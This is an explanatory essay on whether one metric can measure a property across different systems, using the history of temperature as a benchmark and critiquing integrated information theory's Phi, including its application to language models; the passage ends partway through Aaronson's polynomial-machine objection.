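# Warning signs when one metric claims to measure a property in every kind of system

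## What it takes to measure one property in different materials: the case of temperature

A cross-substrate metric is a number that its proponents say measures the same property in systems made of different materials. Researchers have proposed such metrics for consciousness, intelligence, agency and deception, and hope to use them to score systems such as hospital patients, animals, electronic circuits and language models. Some have practical reasons, such as finding out whether an unresponsive patient is aware or whether an AI model is deceiving its users. Others want to test a theory of what consciousness or intelligence is.

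All these proposals raise the question of what must be true before anyone can compare one number across a brain, an insect and a language model and conclude that one has more of the property than another. Physicists have answered this question for temperature. A reading of 40 °C means the same thing for a cup of tea, a steel rail and the air in a greenhouse, although these materials have very little in common. Developing such a measure took more than two centuries, and historians know the steps well enough to use them as a standard for other metrics.

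### Terms

A system's substrate is its physical material and construction, such as neurons in a brain or silicon chips in the computer that runs a language model. The construct is the property someone wants to measure, and the metric is the rule that turns observations into a score. In an English examination, the construct is comprehension of English and the metric is the number of correct answers. A candidate who has memorised the answer key can score well while understanding little English. Validation means gathering evidence that a score reflects the construct and nothing else. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the psychologist Denny Borsboom's strict standard for validity, which requires that the property exist and that variations in it cause the variations in scores.

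Researchers often can't measure a construct directly, so they measure something else in its place. The substitute is an approximation if its error has a known limit, and a proxy if it doesn't. For example, 22/7 is an approximation of pi, with an error of less than 0.002. Verbal report is a proxy for conscious experience. Browning and Veit (2020), in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness*, point out that a person may be conscious of something in the moment but fail to recall it later, or be unable to report it.

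Ground truth means knowing whether a system has the property without relying on the metric. An ultrasound scan provides it for a pregnancy test. Ground truth is scarce for consciousness. Browning and Veit explain that researchers must show an indicator is absent in systems without consciousness to validate it, but they can't tell which systems those are without a valid indicator. A metric's calibration population is the set of systems with known status used to set its scale or cut-off, such as a hundred healthy adults tested awake and again under anaesthesia.

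A test's sensitivity is the share of systems with the property that it flags, and its specificity is the share of systems without the property that it clears. A test that flags 90 of 100 cases and clears 80 of 100 non-cases has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 80 per cent. These figures hold for the population tested. Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) discuss the example of command following in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*. Doctors ask an unresponsive patient to imagine playing tennis, record the brain's activity and look for the pattern that healthy people produce. Success is a reliable sign of consciousness in humans, but it might be a poor one in certain AI systems, which could follow commands whether or not they are conscious.

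### Defining, detecting and comparing

Proponents of a metric may claim that its formula defines the property, so that having the property just means having a certain value. They may claim that the metric detects the property, so that its scores distinguish systems that have it from those that lack it. Or they may claim that its values are comparable between kinds of system, so that a score of 40 indicates as much of the property in an insect as in a brain. People often treat these claims as one, although each needs its own evidence.

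A property can be detected without being defined or measured in a way that allows comparison. Miners took canaries underground because the birds collapsed in carbon monoxide before people did. The collapse revealed the gas but did not define it, and collapse times would have been useless for comparing the gas in two places if one observer had used a canary and the other a mouse. A property can also be defined without being detected, as the example of temperature will show.

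Comparison has grades. The psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by what their numbers support, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard examples. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. Degrees Celsius do have equal steps, yet an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero is arbitrary. The Kelvin scale has a real zero and so supports ratios as well. Anyone who writes that system A has twice the consciousness of system B needs a scale of the Kelvin kind, and needs it to hold across both substrates. (Psychologists test a related condition between groups of people under the name of measurement invariance.)

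All three claims now hold for temperature, but they became true at different times. People could detect differences in heat long before they could compare degrees, and they compared degrees for decades before anyone defined temperature without relying on a particular material.

### Fixed points

In February 1615 Giovanni Francesco Sagredo wrote to Galileo that the new instruments showed well water to be colder in winter than in summer, although the senses judge otherwise. *Temperature in and out of equilibrium* (Puglisi, Sarracino and Vulpiani, 2017) quotes the letter and explains that touch is unreliable because skin responds partly to the flow of heat, so metal feels colder than wood at the same temperature. People first trusted thermometers because they roughly agreed with the sense of hot and cold, and later trusted them over that sense when the two disagreed.

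These thermometers had no common scale. Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman marked the degrees by his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another" (quoted in NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture notes). The notes follow *Inventing Temperature* (2004), in which the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang reconstructs how thermometry became reliable. A curator's comment on *My number 1 epistemology book recommendation*, a review on the forum LessWrong, calls the book "a sort of unofficial canon" for people who study how sciences begin.

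The remedy for private standards was the fixed point, a phenomenon that always occurs at the same temperature. Boiling water was difficult to use as one, as Granados Mateo explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, retelling Chang's account. When the Royal Society appointed a committee on the problem in 1776, the best thermometers gave boiling points that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Air pressure explained part of the difference, but the manner of boiling also seemed to matter. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air, and the airless water then reached 112.2 °C at normal pressure before it boiled explosively. The temperature of saturated steam at a stated pressure, measured with the thermometer in the steam rather than the liquid, was a better standard. Chang concludes that if defensible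 fixed points "do not occur naturally, they must be manufactured".

### Two thermometers that agree at both ends

Fixed points settle two numbers on the scale and leave open everything in between. Take a glass tube of fluid, mark its level in melting ice as 0 and its level in steam as 100, and divide the space between into equal parts. If V is the volume of the fluid, the reading is

100 × (V − V₀) / (V₁₀₀ − V₀),

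where V₀ and V₁₀₀ are the volumes at the two fixed points. The formula gives 0 in ice and 100 in steam for any fluid that expands between them. Chang's figures for three fluids in the same baths are these:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose a heater takes ten minutes to warm a bath from 0 to 50 degrees on a mercury thermometer, and ten more to bring it to 100. The bath warmed at a steady rate according to the mercury thermometer, but an alcohol thermometer shows a gain of 44 degrees in the first ten minutes and 56 in the second, so the warming sped up. Observers using the two thermometers would write down different laws of heating. The thermometers agree at 0 and 100 because their makers marked the tubes to match at those points, so that agreement doesn't support either law.

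To find out which fluid expands evenly with temperature, observers need to measure the temperature with a thermometer they already trust. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. In general, a researcher who wants to measure a quantity X but can observe only Y needs a law X = f(Y). Testing that law requires values of both X and Y, but nobody can observe X.

De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing equal amounts of water at freezing and boiling point. He calculated that the mixture would be exactly halfway between the two, or 40 on a scale that put boiling at 80. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he chose mercury. As the NYU notes explain, his calculation assumes that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. John Dalton argued from his own theory of heat that the true temperature of such mixtures was higher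 than De Luc's figure. The French mineralogist René-Just Haüy argued from a rival theory that it was lower, and neither could settle the matter without an undisputed thermometer.

Ernst Mach held that no fluid expands more uniformly than another until somebody picks a standard by convention, so there was no correct standard to discover. The physicist Percy Bridgman went further in 1927, arguing that each measuring operation defines a separate concept, so length measured with a ruler and length measured with a light pulse are strictly two quantities. Few philosophers accept that today, but Bridgman's practical advice has lasted better. He said that scientists who extend a quantity to a new domain should check by experiment that the old and new operations still agree where they overlap.

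### Regnault's test

In the 1840s, the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault made progress without first settling which thermometer was correct. He tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other when he varied something that should not affect the reading. Mercury thermometers made with different glass disagreed. When the air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of crystal read 360.5 °C and another made with ordinary glass read 354 °C. Two air thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C.

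The test assumes very little. It relies on what Chang calls the principle of single value: a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. If two mercury thermometers give different values for the same bath, at least one is wrong. Regnault could know this without any theory of heat, whereas De Luc's method had needed one.

A thermometer can pass Regnault's test and still be wrong, because two types might each be self-consistent yet disagree with each other, and the test could not show which was right. Regnault found a mild case of this among gas thermometers, where one filled with an acidic sulphur gas read almost 3 degrees lower than one filled with air at around 320 °C. His air thermometer also contained a mercury thermometer, which measured the temperature of the air in the connecting tubes. Chang defends this arrangement, arguing that there was too little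 air in the tubes for the error to matter much.

### A scale that belongs to no substance

In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, accepted Regnault's air thermometer as the best instrument available. But its degrees depended on how one gas expands, so strictly speaking the scale was only "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". Thomson wanted a definition that didn't depend on any particular substance, and he based one on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines.

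A heat engine takes heat from a hot body, turns some of it into work and gives the rest to a cold body. Carnot showed in 1824 that for a perfect engine, one that could run equally well in reverse, the work it gets from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures, not on the fluid inside. The modern argument is that if a perfect steam engine got more work than a perfect air engine from the same heat, the steam engine could drive the air engine in reverse, put back all the heat it had taken from the hot body, and still have work to spare. Together, the engines would turn heat from the cold body into work with no other effect, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

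In 1848 Thomson chose degrees such that one unit of heat, falling through one degree, yields the same work anywhere on the scale. The physicist James Joule then persuaded him that an engine uses up part of the heat it takes in, which Carnot had denied, and in 1854 Thomson gave the definition that physicists still use. If a perfect engine takes in heat Q₁ at one temperature and gives out Q₂ at the other, then

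T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂.

Puglisi and colleagues show why this yields a consistent scale. If one engine runs from body 1 to body 2 and another from body 2 to body 3, the ratio of heats for the whole chain, Q₃/Q₁, is the product of Q₂/Q₁ and Q₃/Q₂. Each ratio depends only on the two bodies concerned, so this can hold for every choice of bodies only if each body has its own number, its temperature, and the ratio of heats equals the ratio of those numbers. For example, if a perfect engine takes 373 joules from steam, gives 273 joules to melting ice and does 100 joules of work, the ratio of their temperatures is 373 to 273. The convention that they differ by 100 degrees then sets them at 373 and 273.

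Absolute temperature was defined using a perfect engine, which has no friction and lets no heat cross a temperature difference. Nobody can build one, so the definition alone gave no way to measure temperature. Thomson and Joule solved this problem using gases. Theory implied that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would give the absolute temperature exactly, and that such a gas would keep its temperature when forced through a narrow opening. Real gases cool a little, and from the amount of cooling Thomson and Joule calculated the error of a real air thermometer. The NYU notes reproduce their table, in which the error is about 0.04 degrees at most between 0 and 100 degrees, and about 0.4 degrees at 300. This made the air thermometer, previously only a proxy for absolute temperature, an approximation with a known limit on its error.

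The corrections were themselves circular, since Joule and Thomson used air-thermometer readings to compute the errors of the air thermometer. Chang's answer, the central idea of *Inventing Temperature*, is that repeating such a circular correction can improve the measurement each time. A later procedure from the 1880s makes the steps explicit. It uses the law of a real gas in the form pv = (1 − φ)RT, where φ is a small departure from the ideal. Scientists estimate φ with air-thermometer readings in place of the unknown T, use that estimate to correct the thermometer, estimate φ again with the corrected readings, and continue. Chang calls this epistemic iteration. Scientists start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better theory, and use the theory to correct the standard. The process succeeds only if the corrections shrink at each round and bring every gas to the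 same value. Joule and Thomson stopped after one round, which was too soon by this criterion.

### Why there is one quantity to measure

Everything so far assumes that copper, water and air share a single quantity. This assumption rests on the zeroth law of thermodynamics, an observation so familiar that physicists named it only in the 1930s, long after the other laws. According to this law, if bodies A and B are each in thermal equilibrium with a third body C, so that no heat flows when they touch it, then A and B are in equilibrium with each other.

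Puglisi and colleagues show how a common quantity follows. Let each body be a fluid with pressure P and volume V. If A and C are in equilibrium, then the pressure of C is some function of A's state and C's volume, f₁(P_A, V_A, V_C). If B and C are in equilibrium, the same pressure equals another function, f₂(P_B, V_B, V_C). So f₁ = f₂. But by the zeroth law A and B are then in equilibrium with each other, and that condition concerns A and B alone, so V_C has to drop out of the equation. What remains has the form

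φ₁(P_A, V_A) = φ₂(P_B, V_B).

Each substance has its own formula for temperature, and the formulas give two bodies the same value exactly when no heat flows between them on contact.

Not every relation can be captured by giving each thing a number and checking whether the numbers match. For example, two people can each be within earshot of a third but out of earshot of each other. Experiments can show whether thermal equilibrium has the same problem, and they are easy to do because any two bodies can touch. The formula for consciousness or agency may well differ between a brain and a language model, as the formula for temperature does between copper and air, but no known form of contact shows when the two have equal values.

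### Where temperature stops being one number

The argument from the zeroth law is about equilibrium. *The zeroth law of thermodynamics is redundant* (2018) derives the law from the second law and states that absolute temperature is well defined for heat reservoirs but should not be expected to make sense for an arbitrary system without further assumptions. Outside equilibrium, physicists can still define temperature, but in too many ways. *Heat propagation in rotating relativistic bodies* (2025) treats a family of definitions as equally acceptable, as long as each reduces to the ordinary temperature in equilibrium.

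Hecht, Caprini and colleagues (2024), in *How to define temperature in active systems?*, measured the disagreement in simulations of particles that propel themselves, as swimming bacteria do. One common definition uses the energy of motion, which for particles that do not interact gives

k_B T_kin = k_B T_b + m v₀² α.

Here T_b is the temperature of the surrounding fluid, m the mass of a particle, v₀ its swimming speed, k_B a constant of nature and α a factor between 0 and 1. If the swimming stops, the last term vanishes and the two temperatures are equal. While the particles swim, this definition gives heavy ones a higher temperature than light ones at the same speed in the same fluid. Definitions based on how far the particles spread hardly depend on mass. The definitions fell into two groups, with close agreement within each group and large differences between them. A researcher who had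 tried three methods from one group would have got three matching values and missed the disagreement with the other group.

Living cells may offer a real case. In 2018 a team using a fluorescent probe found the inside of mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, to be at least 10 degrees hotter than the rest of the cell, and later experiments with other techniques found differences of 1 to 10 degrees. Leighton and Machta (2026), in *Nonequilibrium fluctuations could explain the hot mitochondria paradox*, note that keeping a body of that size 10 degrees above the surrounding water would take about 100,000 times the power of the whole cell. They suggest that the probes work properly and that the readings are still not temperatures in the ordinary sense. A cell is full of fluctuations that do not come from heat, and a probe picks up more or less of them depending on how quickly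 it responds. In their simple model the reading is

T_meas = T + Θ × τ_p / (τ_p + τ_a),

where Θ is the strength of the extra fluctuations expressed in degrees, τ_a is how long they persist and τ_p is the response time of the probe. With a true temperature of 310 kelvin and Θ of 20, a probe ten times slower than the fluctuations reads about 328, while a probe ten times faster reads about 312. Both would agree perfectly in any bath at equilibrium. Those baths are the probes' calibration population, and a mitochondrion does not belong to it. The explanation predicts that slower probes give higher readings, which is still to be tested.

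### Agreement between methods, and the reason for it

Within its domain, temperature had two kinds of support. One was agreement between methods with little in common. The French physicist Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury, which a mercury thermometer cannot do. He used an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple (a junction of two metals whose voltage changes with temperature). Granados Mateo recounts that the results converged around −40 °C. There was no secure basis for trusting any one of these instruments at such low temperatures, but there is no obvious reason why a gas, a liquid and an electrical junction would all be wrong by the same amount.

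Agreement alone is limited evidence that measurements are accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that inaccurate measurements may share a bias and so converge on a wrong value. The potter Josiah Wedgwood tried to measure furnace temperatures by the shrinkage of clay, and a dispute over those temperatures followed. Chang judges that each rival standard was as poorly established as Wedgwood's. According to the NYU notes, the rivals' main strength was that they agreed with each other.

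The other support was a theory that accounts for the agreement. In statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of bodies from that of their particles, the entropy S measures how many microscopic arrangements a body can take up at energy E, and temperature follows from

1/T = ∂S/∂E.

When two bodies touch, energy passes between them as long as one gains more entropy from it than the other loses. The transfer stops when ∂S/∂E is the same in both. This holds for any material, because arrangements can be counted for copper as well as for air. Hecht and colleagues use the same relation to derive a general formula for T that contains an almost freely chosen function. One choice gives a temperature based on the speeds of the particles, another gives one based on the forces between them, and in equilibrium every permitted choice gives the same value. That is why a liquid thermometer, an infrared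 thermometer and a vapour-pressure thermometer agree. The derivation assumes equilibrium, so physicists know not to rely on this agreement for systems outside equilibrium, such as the swimming particles.

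## Phi: how integrated information becomes a number

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, is an attempt to give consciousness a universal scale, as absolute temperature did for heat. According to the theory, an experience is identical to a certain structure of causes and effects inside a physical system, and Φ (the Greek letter phi), a number computed from that structure, is the amount of consciousness the system has. The formula refers only to causes and effects, so the system could be a brain, an octopus or a microchip.

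Phi is meant to define consciousness and to compare it across all substrates on one scale. IIT's proponents regard consciousness as a property that, like mass and charge, doesn't depend on any observer. Barrett and Mediano (2019) argue in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* that this requires a formula that gives a value for every physical system and has no rival that fits the theory's starting points equally well.

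### Two units that copy each other

The full calculation is long, and an early, much simpler measure shows the idea behind it. It compares what a whole system reveals about its own next state with what the parts reveal about theirs:

I(whole now; whole next) − sum of I(part now; part next).

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

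Suppose two units, A and B, are each either 0 or 1, and all four joint states are equally likely at first. In the first system, each unit copies the other, so 01 becomes 10. The pair's present state determines which of four equally likely states comes next, so it provides 2 bits of information. A's present state provides no information about A's next state, because that comes from B, and the same is true of B. The score is the information from the whole minus the information from the parts, or 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

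In the second system, each unit copies itself. The whole still carries 2 bits about its next state, but now A and B each carry 1 bit about their own next state. The score is 2 − (1 + 1) = 0, meaning that treating the units as two separate systems loses no information.

Even here the result depends on a judgement about what integration means. *A Principled Infotheoretic φ-like Measure* (Griffith, 2014) proposes a rival measure, ψ, which counts only what the parts reveal jointly about the next state of the whole. That next state holds the same two bits in both systems, wherever each bit ends up, so ψ is provably equal for the two. No unit in either system combines information from two sources, and Griffith thinks the right value for both is zero.

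### From experience to a formula

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues set out the current version of the theory in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022). They start from six properties they consider true of every possible experience, and pair each with a requirement for the physical system.

| Property | What it means for an experience | What it requires of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is something | Its units have causes and effects |
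| Intrinsicality | It exists for itself | It has causes and effects within itself |
| Information | It is this specific experience | It picks out one specific cause and one specific effect |
| Integration | It is one whole | It does so as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately |
| Exclusion | It contains this much, no more and no less | It consists of one definite set of units |
| Composition | It has structure | Subsets of its units have causes and effects of their own, which overlap |

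Albantakis and colleagues treat the properties of experience as beyond doubt, but describe the step from these to physical requirements as an "inference to a good explanation". A reader could therefore accept all six properties and still reject the formula. The list is also open to question. In *Integrated information theory*, a generally sympathetic review, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) consider exclusion, one of the six, a reasonable assumption that introspection doesn't make obvious.

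The calculation starts from a table of transition probabilities. The published version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes a system as a finite set of units that change state in discrete steps. To fill in the table, a researcher would put the system into each possible state and record the probability of each state that could follow. A system of two binary units needs a table with 16 entries, and a system of ten needs more than a million.

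The next step is to compare the effect of the present state with chance, where chance means the average over all possible present states with equal weight. A brain may spend nearly all its time in a tiny fraction of its possible states, but the rare ones count just as much. The reason is that observed frequencies depend on when and for how long someone was watching, and Φ must not depend on an observer. If p is the probability that the present state leads to a certain next state, and p₀ is the probability of that next state by chance, the intrinsic information is

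p × log₂(p / p₀).

For the units that copy each other, state 01 leads to 10 with certainty and the chance level is 1/4, so the result is 1 × log₂ 4 = 2. The next state with the highest value counts as the system's effect, and a similar formula gives its cause.

Next comes integration. The researcher divides the units into parts, cuts connections between the parts and replaces the missing signals with random noise. If p_cut is the probability of the same effect after the cut, the loss is

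p × log₂(p / p_cut).

Cutting both connections between the units that copy each other makes each unit's next state a coin toss, so the probability of the state 10 drops from 1 to 1/4, a loss of 2 bits. The units that copy themselves have no connections between them to cut, so their loss is 0.

These values match the early measure only because each unit always copies the other correctly. If each unit copies the other correctly nine times out of ten, the early measure gives 1.06, while the version 4.0 formula gives 0.81 × log₂(0.81 / 0.25) = 1.37.

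A larger system can be cut in many ways, and the calculation uses the weakest cut, which has the smallest loss relative to the number of connections it severs. (In the example, the loss is 1 for cutting one connection and 2 for cutting both. The loss per connection is the same, so the rule for ties selects the cut with the larger total loss.) The calculation covers causes as well as effects, and the smaller of the two results is the system integrated information, φs, or "small phi".

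So far the researcher has chosen which units to include. That choice matters because, as Griffith pointed out, adding a single disconnected unit to an integrated system reduces the score to zero. IIT therefore computes φs for every possible set of units and, where sets overlap, keeps only the one with the highest value. In a worked example in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, a system of three units has a φs of 0.13, two of those units on their own have 0.17, and one alone has 0.04. The pair has the highest value, so according to the theory it is a conscious entity, if a minimal one, and the trio is not.

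The researcher has also chosen the grain of the description in space, time and states. The units of a brain could be regions, neurons or molecules, and a time step could last a millisecond or a minute. The states of each unit could also be coarse or fine. Albantakis and colleagues give the example of a neuron with 2 states (silent or firing), 4 states (by number of spikes) or 256. The rule is again to take the combination that gives the highest φs, so the whole procedure has to cover every grain.

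Once the winning set has been found, Φ is the sum of the values of all its distinctions and relations. A subset of units in the set forms a distinction if it has a cause and an effect that its parts don't account for separately. Several distinctions form a relation when their causes or effects concern the same units in the same state. In the pair that copy each other, A fixes the past and future of B, and B fixes those of A, which makes two distinctions worth 1 each. The pair taken together adds no third distinction. The distinctions and relations make up the cause-effect structure, which is supposed to determine what the experience is like.

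### Whether a brain has a value of Φ

Barrett and colleagues argue that this procedure doesn't yield a number for real physical systems. Every step relies on the probability of the next state given the present one. That probability is enough only if the system has no memory, meaning that earlier states make no further difference. The same system may meet this condition at one level of detail but not at another.

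Describing a system more coarsely can make its next state harder to predict. Suppose a counter steps through 1, 2, 3, 4 and back to 1, so the current number always determines the next. If we call 1 and 2 "low" and 3 and 4 "high", the readings run low, low, high, high. After a low reading, the next can be low or high, and an observer can predict which only by remembering the reading before the current one.

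In this case the finer description can solve the problem, because with equal weight on 1 and 2, the probability that high follows low is one half. Barrett and Mediano give an example where this fails. A quantity moves up or down by one at random, without limit, and a coarse description records only whether it is above a threshold. The chance that it will still be above the threshold after the next step depends on how far above it is now. There are infinitely many possible distances, and equal weights on infinitely many values can't add up to 1. Including the whole history doesn't help either, because the result never converges as the history gets longer.

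The theory takes the maximum over all grains, so the maximum is undefined if even one grain has no value. Brains have memory at many levels, from scalp recordings down to the currents through single channels in a cell membrane. Voltages are a further problem because they vary continuously and have no exact upper or lower limit, so it is again impossible to weight all their values equally.

Version 4.0 of IIT begins to explain where the probabilities used to calculate phi could come from. It builds coarse units from finer ones, using a rule that maps each state of the fine units to a state of the coarse unit. If nature had a lowest level with finitely many units, finitely many states and no memory, that level could arguably supply the probabilities for every level above. But Barrett and colleagues note that the most successful theories in physics describe continuous fields changing in continuous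 time. They suggest rebuilding IIT on fields, or on the structure of a system's present state alone, but leave open whether either is possible.

IIT's proponents have answered part of another objection. Barrett and Mediano objected that version 3.0 relied on a distance between states that could be defined in several equally good ways. IIT's proponents use only probabilities in the version 4.0 formula, and they prove that it is the only measure with three properties they want. This proof supports the formula only to the extent that those three properties are justified.

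Calculating phi also takes a lot of computing power. Ten units can be divided into separate parts in 115,974 ways, and twenty in more than 50 trillion, and the full procedure must also search over sets of units and grains. According to Barrett and colleagues, nobody has computed the full procedure for any real physical system. The published examples are small simulated networks of binary units. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, by Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, describes an analysis of a simulated computer with 117 units. This was feasible because information in that design has to pass through a few bottlenecks, which permit shortcuts in the calculation.

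### Proxies, approximations and six measures that disagree

Researchers have published many measurements inspired by Φ and often called them approximations. Barrett and colleagues object that these are only proxies, because nobody knows how large their error could be. Newton's theory of gravity, by contrast, does approximate the path of a rocket, because we can use Einstein's theory to calculate the exact path and how far off Newton's can be. Gross domestic product is a proxy for the standard of living, since no formula connects the two.

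The same number can be both an approximation and a proxy, depending on what someone takes it to measure. Transfer entropy measures how much the past of one signal helps to predict another. Estimates from a finite recording of two scalp signals approximate the transfer entropy between them, because the estimates converge on the true value as the recording gets longer. But they are only a proxy for the information that passes between the brain regions underneath.

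If Φ has no value for a brain, nothing computed from brain recordings can approximate it. By contrast, Thomson and Joule could calculate the air thermometer's error because Thomson had already defined absolute temperature. Barrett and colleagues add that existing proxies reflect at most two of the six properties in the table, integration and information. This includes the most successful proxy, the perturbational complexity index, which scores the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse.

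A proxy could still be useful if it reliably rose and fell with its target. *Measuring Integrated Information* (Mediano, Seth and Barrett, 2018) tested how consistently such measures behave by computing six of them on the same simulated networks. Five descend from a 2008 version of Φ, and the sixth, causal density, expresses a related idea. The simplest network had two units that influenced each other with a fixed strength and also received random noise. The researchers varied how much of this noise the units shared. Sharing more noise makes the units behave more alike without strengthening their connection.

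| Measure | What it calculates | As the units share more noise |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | Information lost by splitting the system | Falls and turns negative |
| Stochastic interaction | Uncertainty gained by splitting the system | Rises without limit |
| Integrated synergy, ψ | Information available only from the parts together | Falls to zero |
| Decoder-based Φ* | Accuracy lost in reconstructing the past after a split | Falls to zero |
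| Geometric Φ | Distance from the nearest model without links between the parts | Stays the same |
| Causal density | Average flow of information between pairs of units | Falls to zero |

The whole-minus-sum score and stochastic interaction are the same formula, rearranged, as long as all states have equal weight. They can differ when researchers use the frequencies they observe, as they must with brain recordings. Suppose that two units each copy their own state, and that an observer sees them only in the states 00 and 11, equally often. The whole carries 1 bit about its next state, and so does each part, so the whole-minus-sum score is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. The stochastic interaction is 0, because splitting the system adds no uncertainty about its next state. If all four possible states had equal weight, both measures would be 0.

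Results for networks of eight units were more encouraging. A fully connected network scored lowest on all six measures, and a ring with one-way connections scored highest or second highest on each. But the order depended partly on the overall strength of the connections. When connections were weaker, two networks that earlier researchers had designed to maximise Φ scored higher than the ring on that measure. Networks that graph theorists would call more complex also scored lower on most of the measures.

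Mediano and colleagues concluded that synergy, Φ* and causal density were worth developing, because all three rose with connection strength and fell with shared noise. They used the same restricted set of cuts for every measure, so the choice of cut can't explain the disagreement among the measures. They did not compute the Φ of versions 3.0 or 4.0, so their study doesn't show how far any of the six measures departs from it. They also warn against treating the six as approximations of the supposedly fundamental quantity.

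Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, classified 420 possible measures by how they split a system, which probability distributions they compare and how they compare them. Requiring a few attractive properties leaves only a handful, but someone has to choose those properties.

### Strong and weak versions of the theory

Marshall and colleagues, IIT proponents who include Tononi, concede that nobody has systematically validated proxies such as Φ* and geometric Φ against φs, and that researchers can't rely on them to test the theory. They plan to develop new estimates and compare them with exact values on networks small enough for exact calculation. They would then measure how the error changes with the size and layout of the network, and extrapolate to larger ones.

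If this works, some proxies will become true approximations, at least for systems such as digital circuits, whose transition probabilities engineers can determine from the design. The extrapolation would still assume that errors in large networks follow the pattern found in small ones. It also would not solve the memory problem, because a better estimate of φs does not help with a system in which φs has no value.

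The evidence that Marshall and colleagues cite in favour of IIT is largely independent of Φ. The cerebellum contains more neurons than the cortex, yet people don't seem to need it for consciousness. Its modules interact little, so its integration should be low. In some seizures, huge numbers of neurons fire in synchrony and the patient loses consciousness, which fits the idea that a conscious brain needs a wide range of possible states. These observations support a link between consciousness and some mixture of integration and variety, but they don't favour the formula of version 4.0 over the many others that give high values to the same mixture.

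In 2022, Mediano, Barrett and other researchers proposed separating two versions of integrated information theory (IIT). Strong IIT identifies consciousness with the quantities in the formula, in every physical system. Weak IIT looks for measures of information that track aspects of consciousness and help to explain them in particular experimental settings. A supporter of weak IIT can use whichever proxy works best in human patients without settling what Φ is for a brain, but weak IIT doesn't justify extending the resulting scores to an octopus or a computer. Only strong IIT claims to provide a metric for every kind of system, and the undefined values are a problem for it.

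Barrett and colleagues still see merit in strong IIT. For example, its account of why visual space feels extended is based on the pattern of connections in a grid of neurons and doesn't require a value for Φ. They also doubt that a single number is the right summary, and would replace Φ with several quantities, including the average of Φ over time and the amount by which the cause-effect structure changes.

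### What researchers have computed for language models

Two papers from January 2026 apply ideas from IIT to language models, and both compute something other than Φ. *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) describes training a model with a reward based on intrinsic information. It treats each token the model produces (a word or piece of a word) as the current state of the system, and computes one value for its cause and one for its effect. The paper rejects Φ as impractical for large systems and leaves integration out, so the score could be high even for a system made of independent parts. According to the paper, a model with these features is not necessarily conscious.

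Under strong IIT, such a score would describe the wrong object. The theory applies to physical units that someone could manipulate, which here belong to the computer and not to the text. Marshall and colleagues therefore work from a machine's architecture, and hold that its function can't settle whether it is conscious.

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) applies integrated information decomposition (ΦID) to the internal components of language models. ΦID separates the information that components hold jointly (synergy) from the information they duplicate (redundancy), and follows both from one moment to the next. For most of the models, the components are attention heads, which determine which earlier words bear on the current one. For a DeepSeek model, they are "experts", which are specialised sub-networks. The researchers chose these units because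 they resemble brain regions. They also had to choose a unit of time, because a language model, unlike a brain, has no natural one, and they counted each generated token as one step. IIT would instead require a search over all possible units and time steps for the combination with the highest φs.

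## Objections to phi: simple grids, equivalent systems and testability

Even if theorists repaired the formula for Φ so that every physical system had a value, they would still have to show that the value measures how conscious the system is. IIT's critics doubt that it does, and one of their best-known arguments starts from a machine so simple that hardly anyone would call it conscious.

### A machine that evaluates polynomials

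The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, argued in 2014 that a high Φ isn't sufficient for consciousness. He shows that some very simple machines have an enormous Φ, and takes it as given that people are more conscious than these machines. In his view, because nobody can observe consciousness in other systems, the only available test of such a theory is whether it agrees with common sense in the clear cases. If it fails there, he sees no reason to trust it about octopuses, fetuses or AI systems.

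His calculation uses an early version of Φ that is much simpler than version 4.0. A machine has n variables, and a fixed rule updates them all at each step. Split the variables into groups A and B, set A's variables at random, hold B's fixed, and ask how uncertain B's next values are:

EI(A→B) = entropy of B's next values, with A random and B fixed.

Adding the influence of B on A gives a total for that split. A very uneven split has a low total simply because a small group can't hold much information. The procedure therefore divides each total by the number of variables in the smaller group and picks the split with the lowest result. Φ is the original total for that split.

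Aaronson's machine treats its n variables as the coefficients of a polynomial and replaces them with the polynomial's values at n points. It does arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number p. With two variables, a and b, and p = 5, the new values are a + b and a + 2b. If a is random and b is fixed, a + 2b is equally likely to be any of five numbers, which is log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits of uncertainty. b has the same influence on a + b, so the total is 4.64 bits. If each variable copied itself, the total would be 0.

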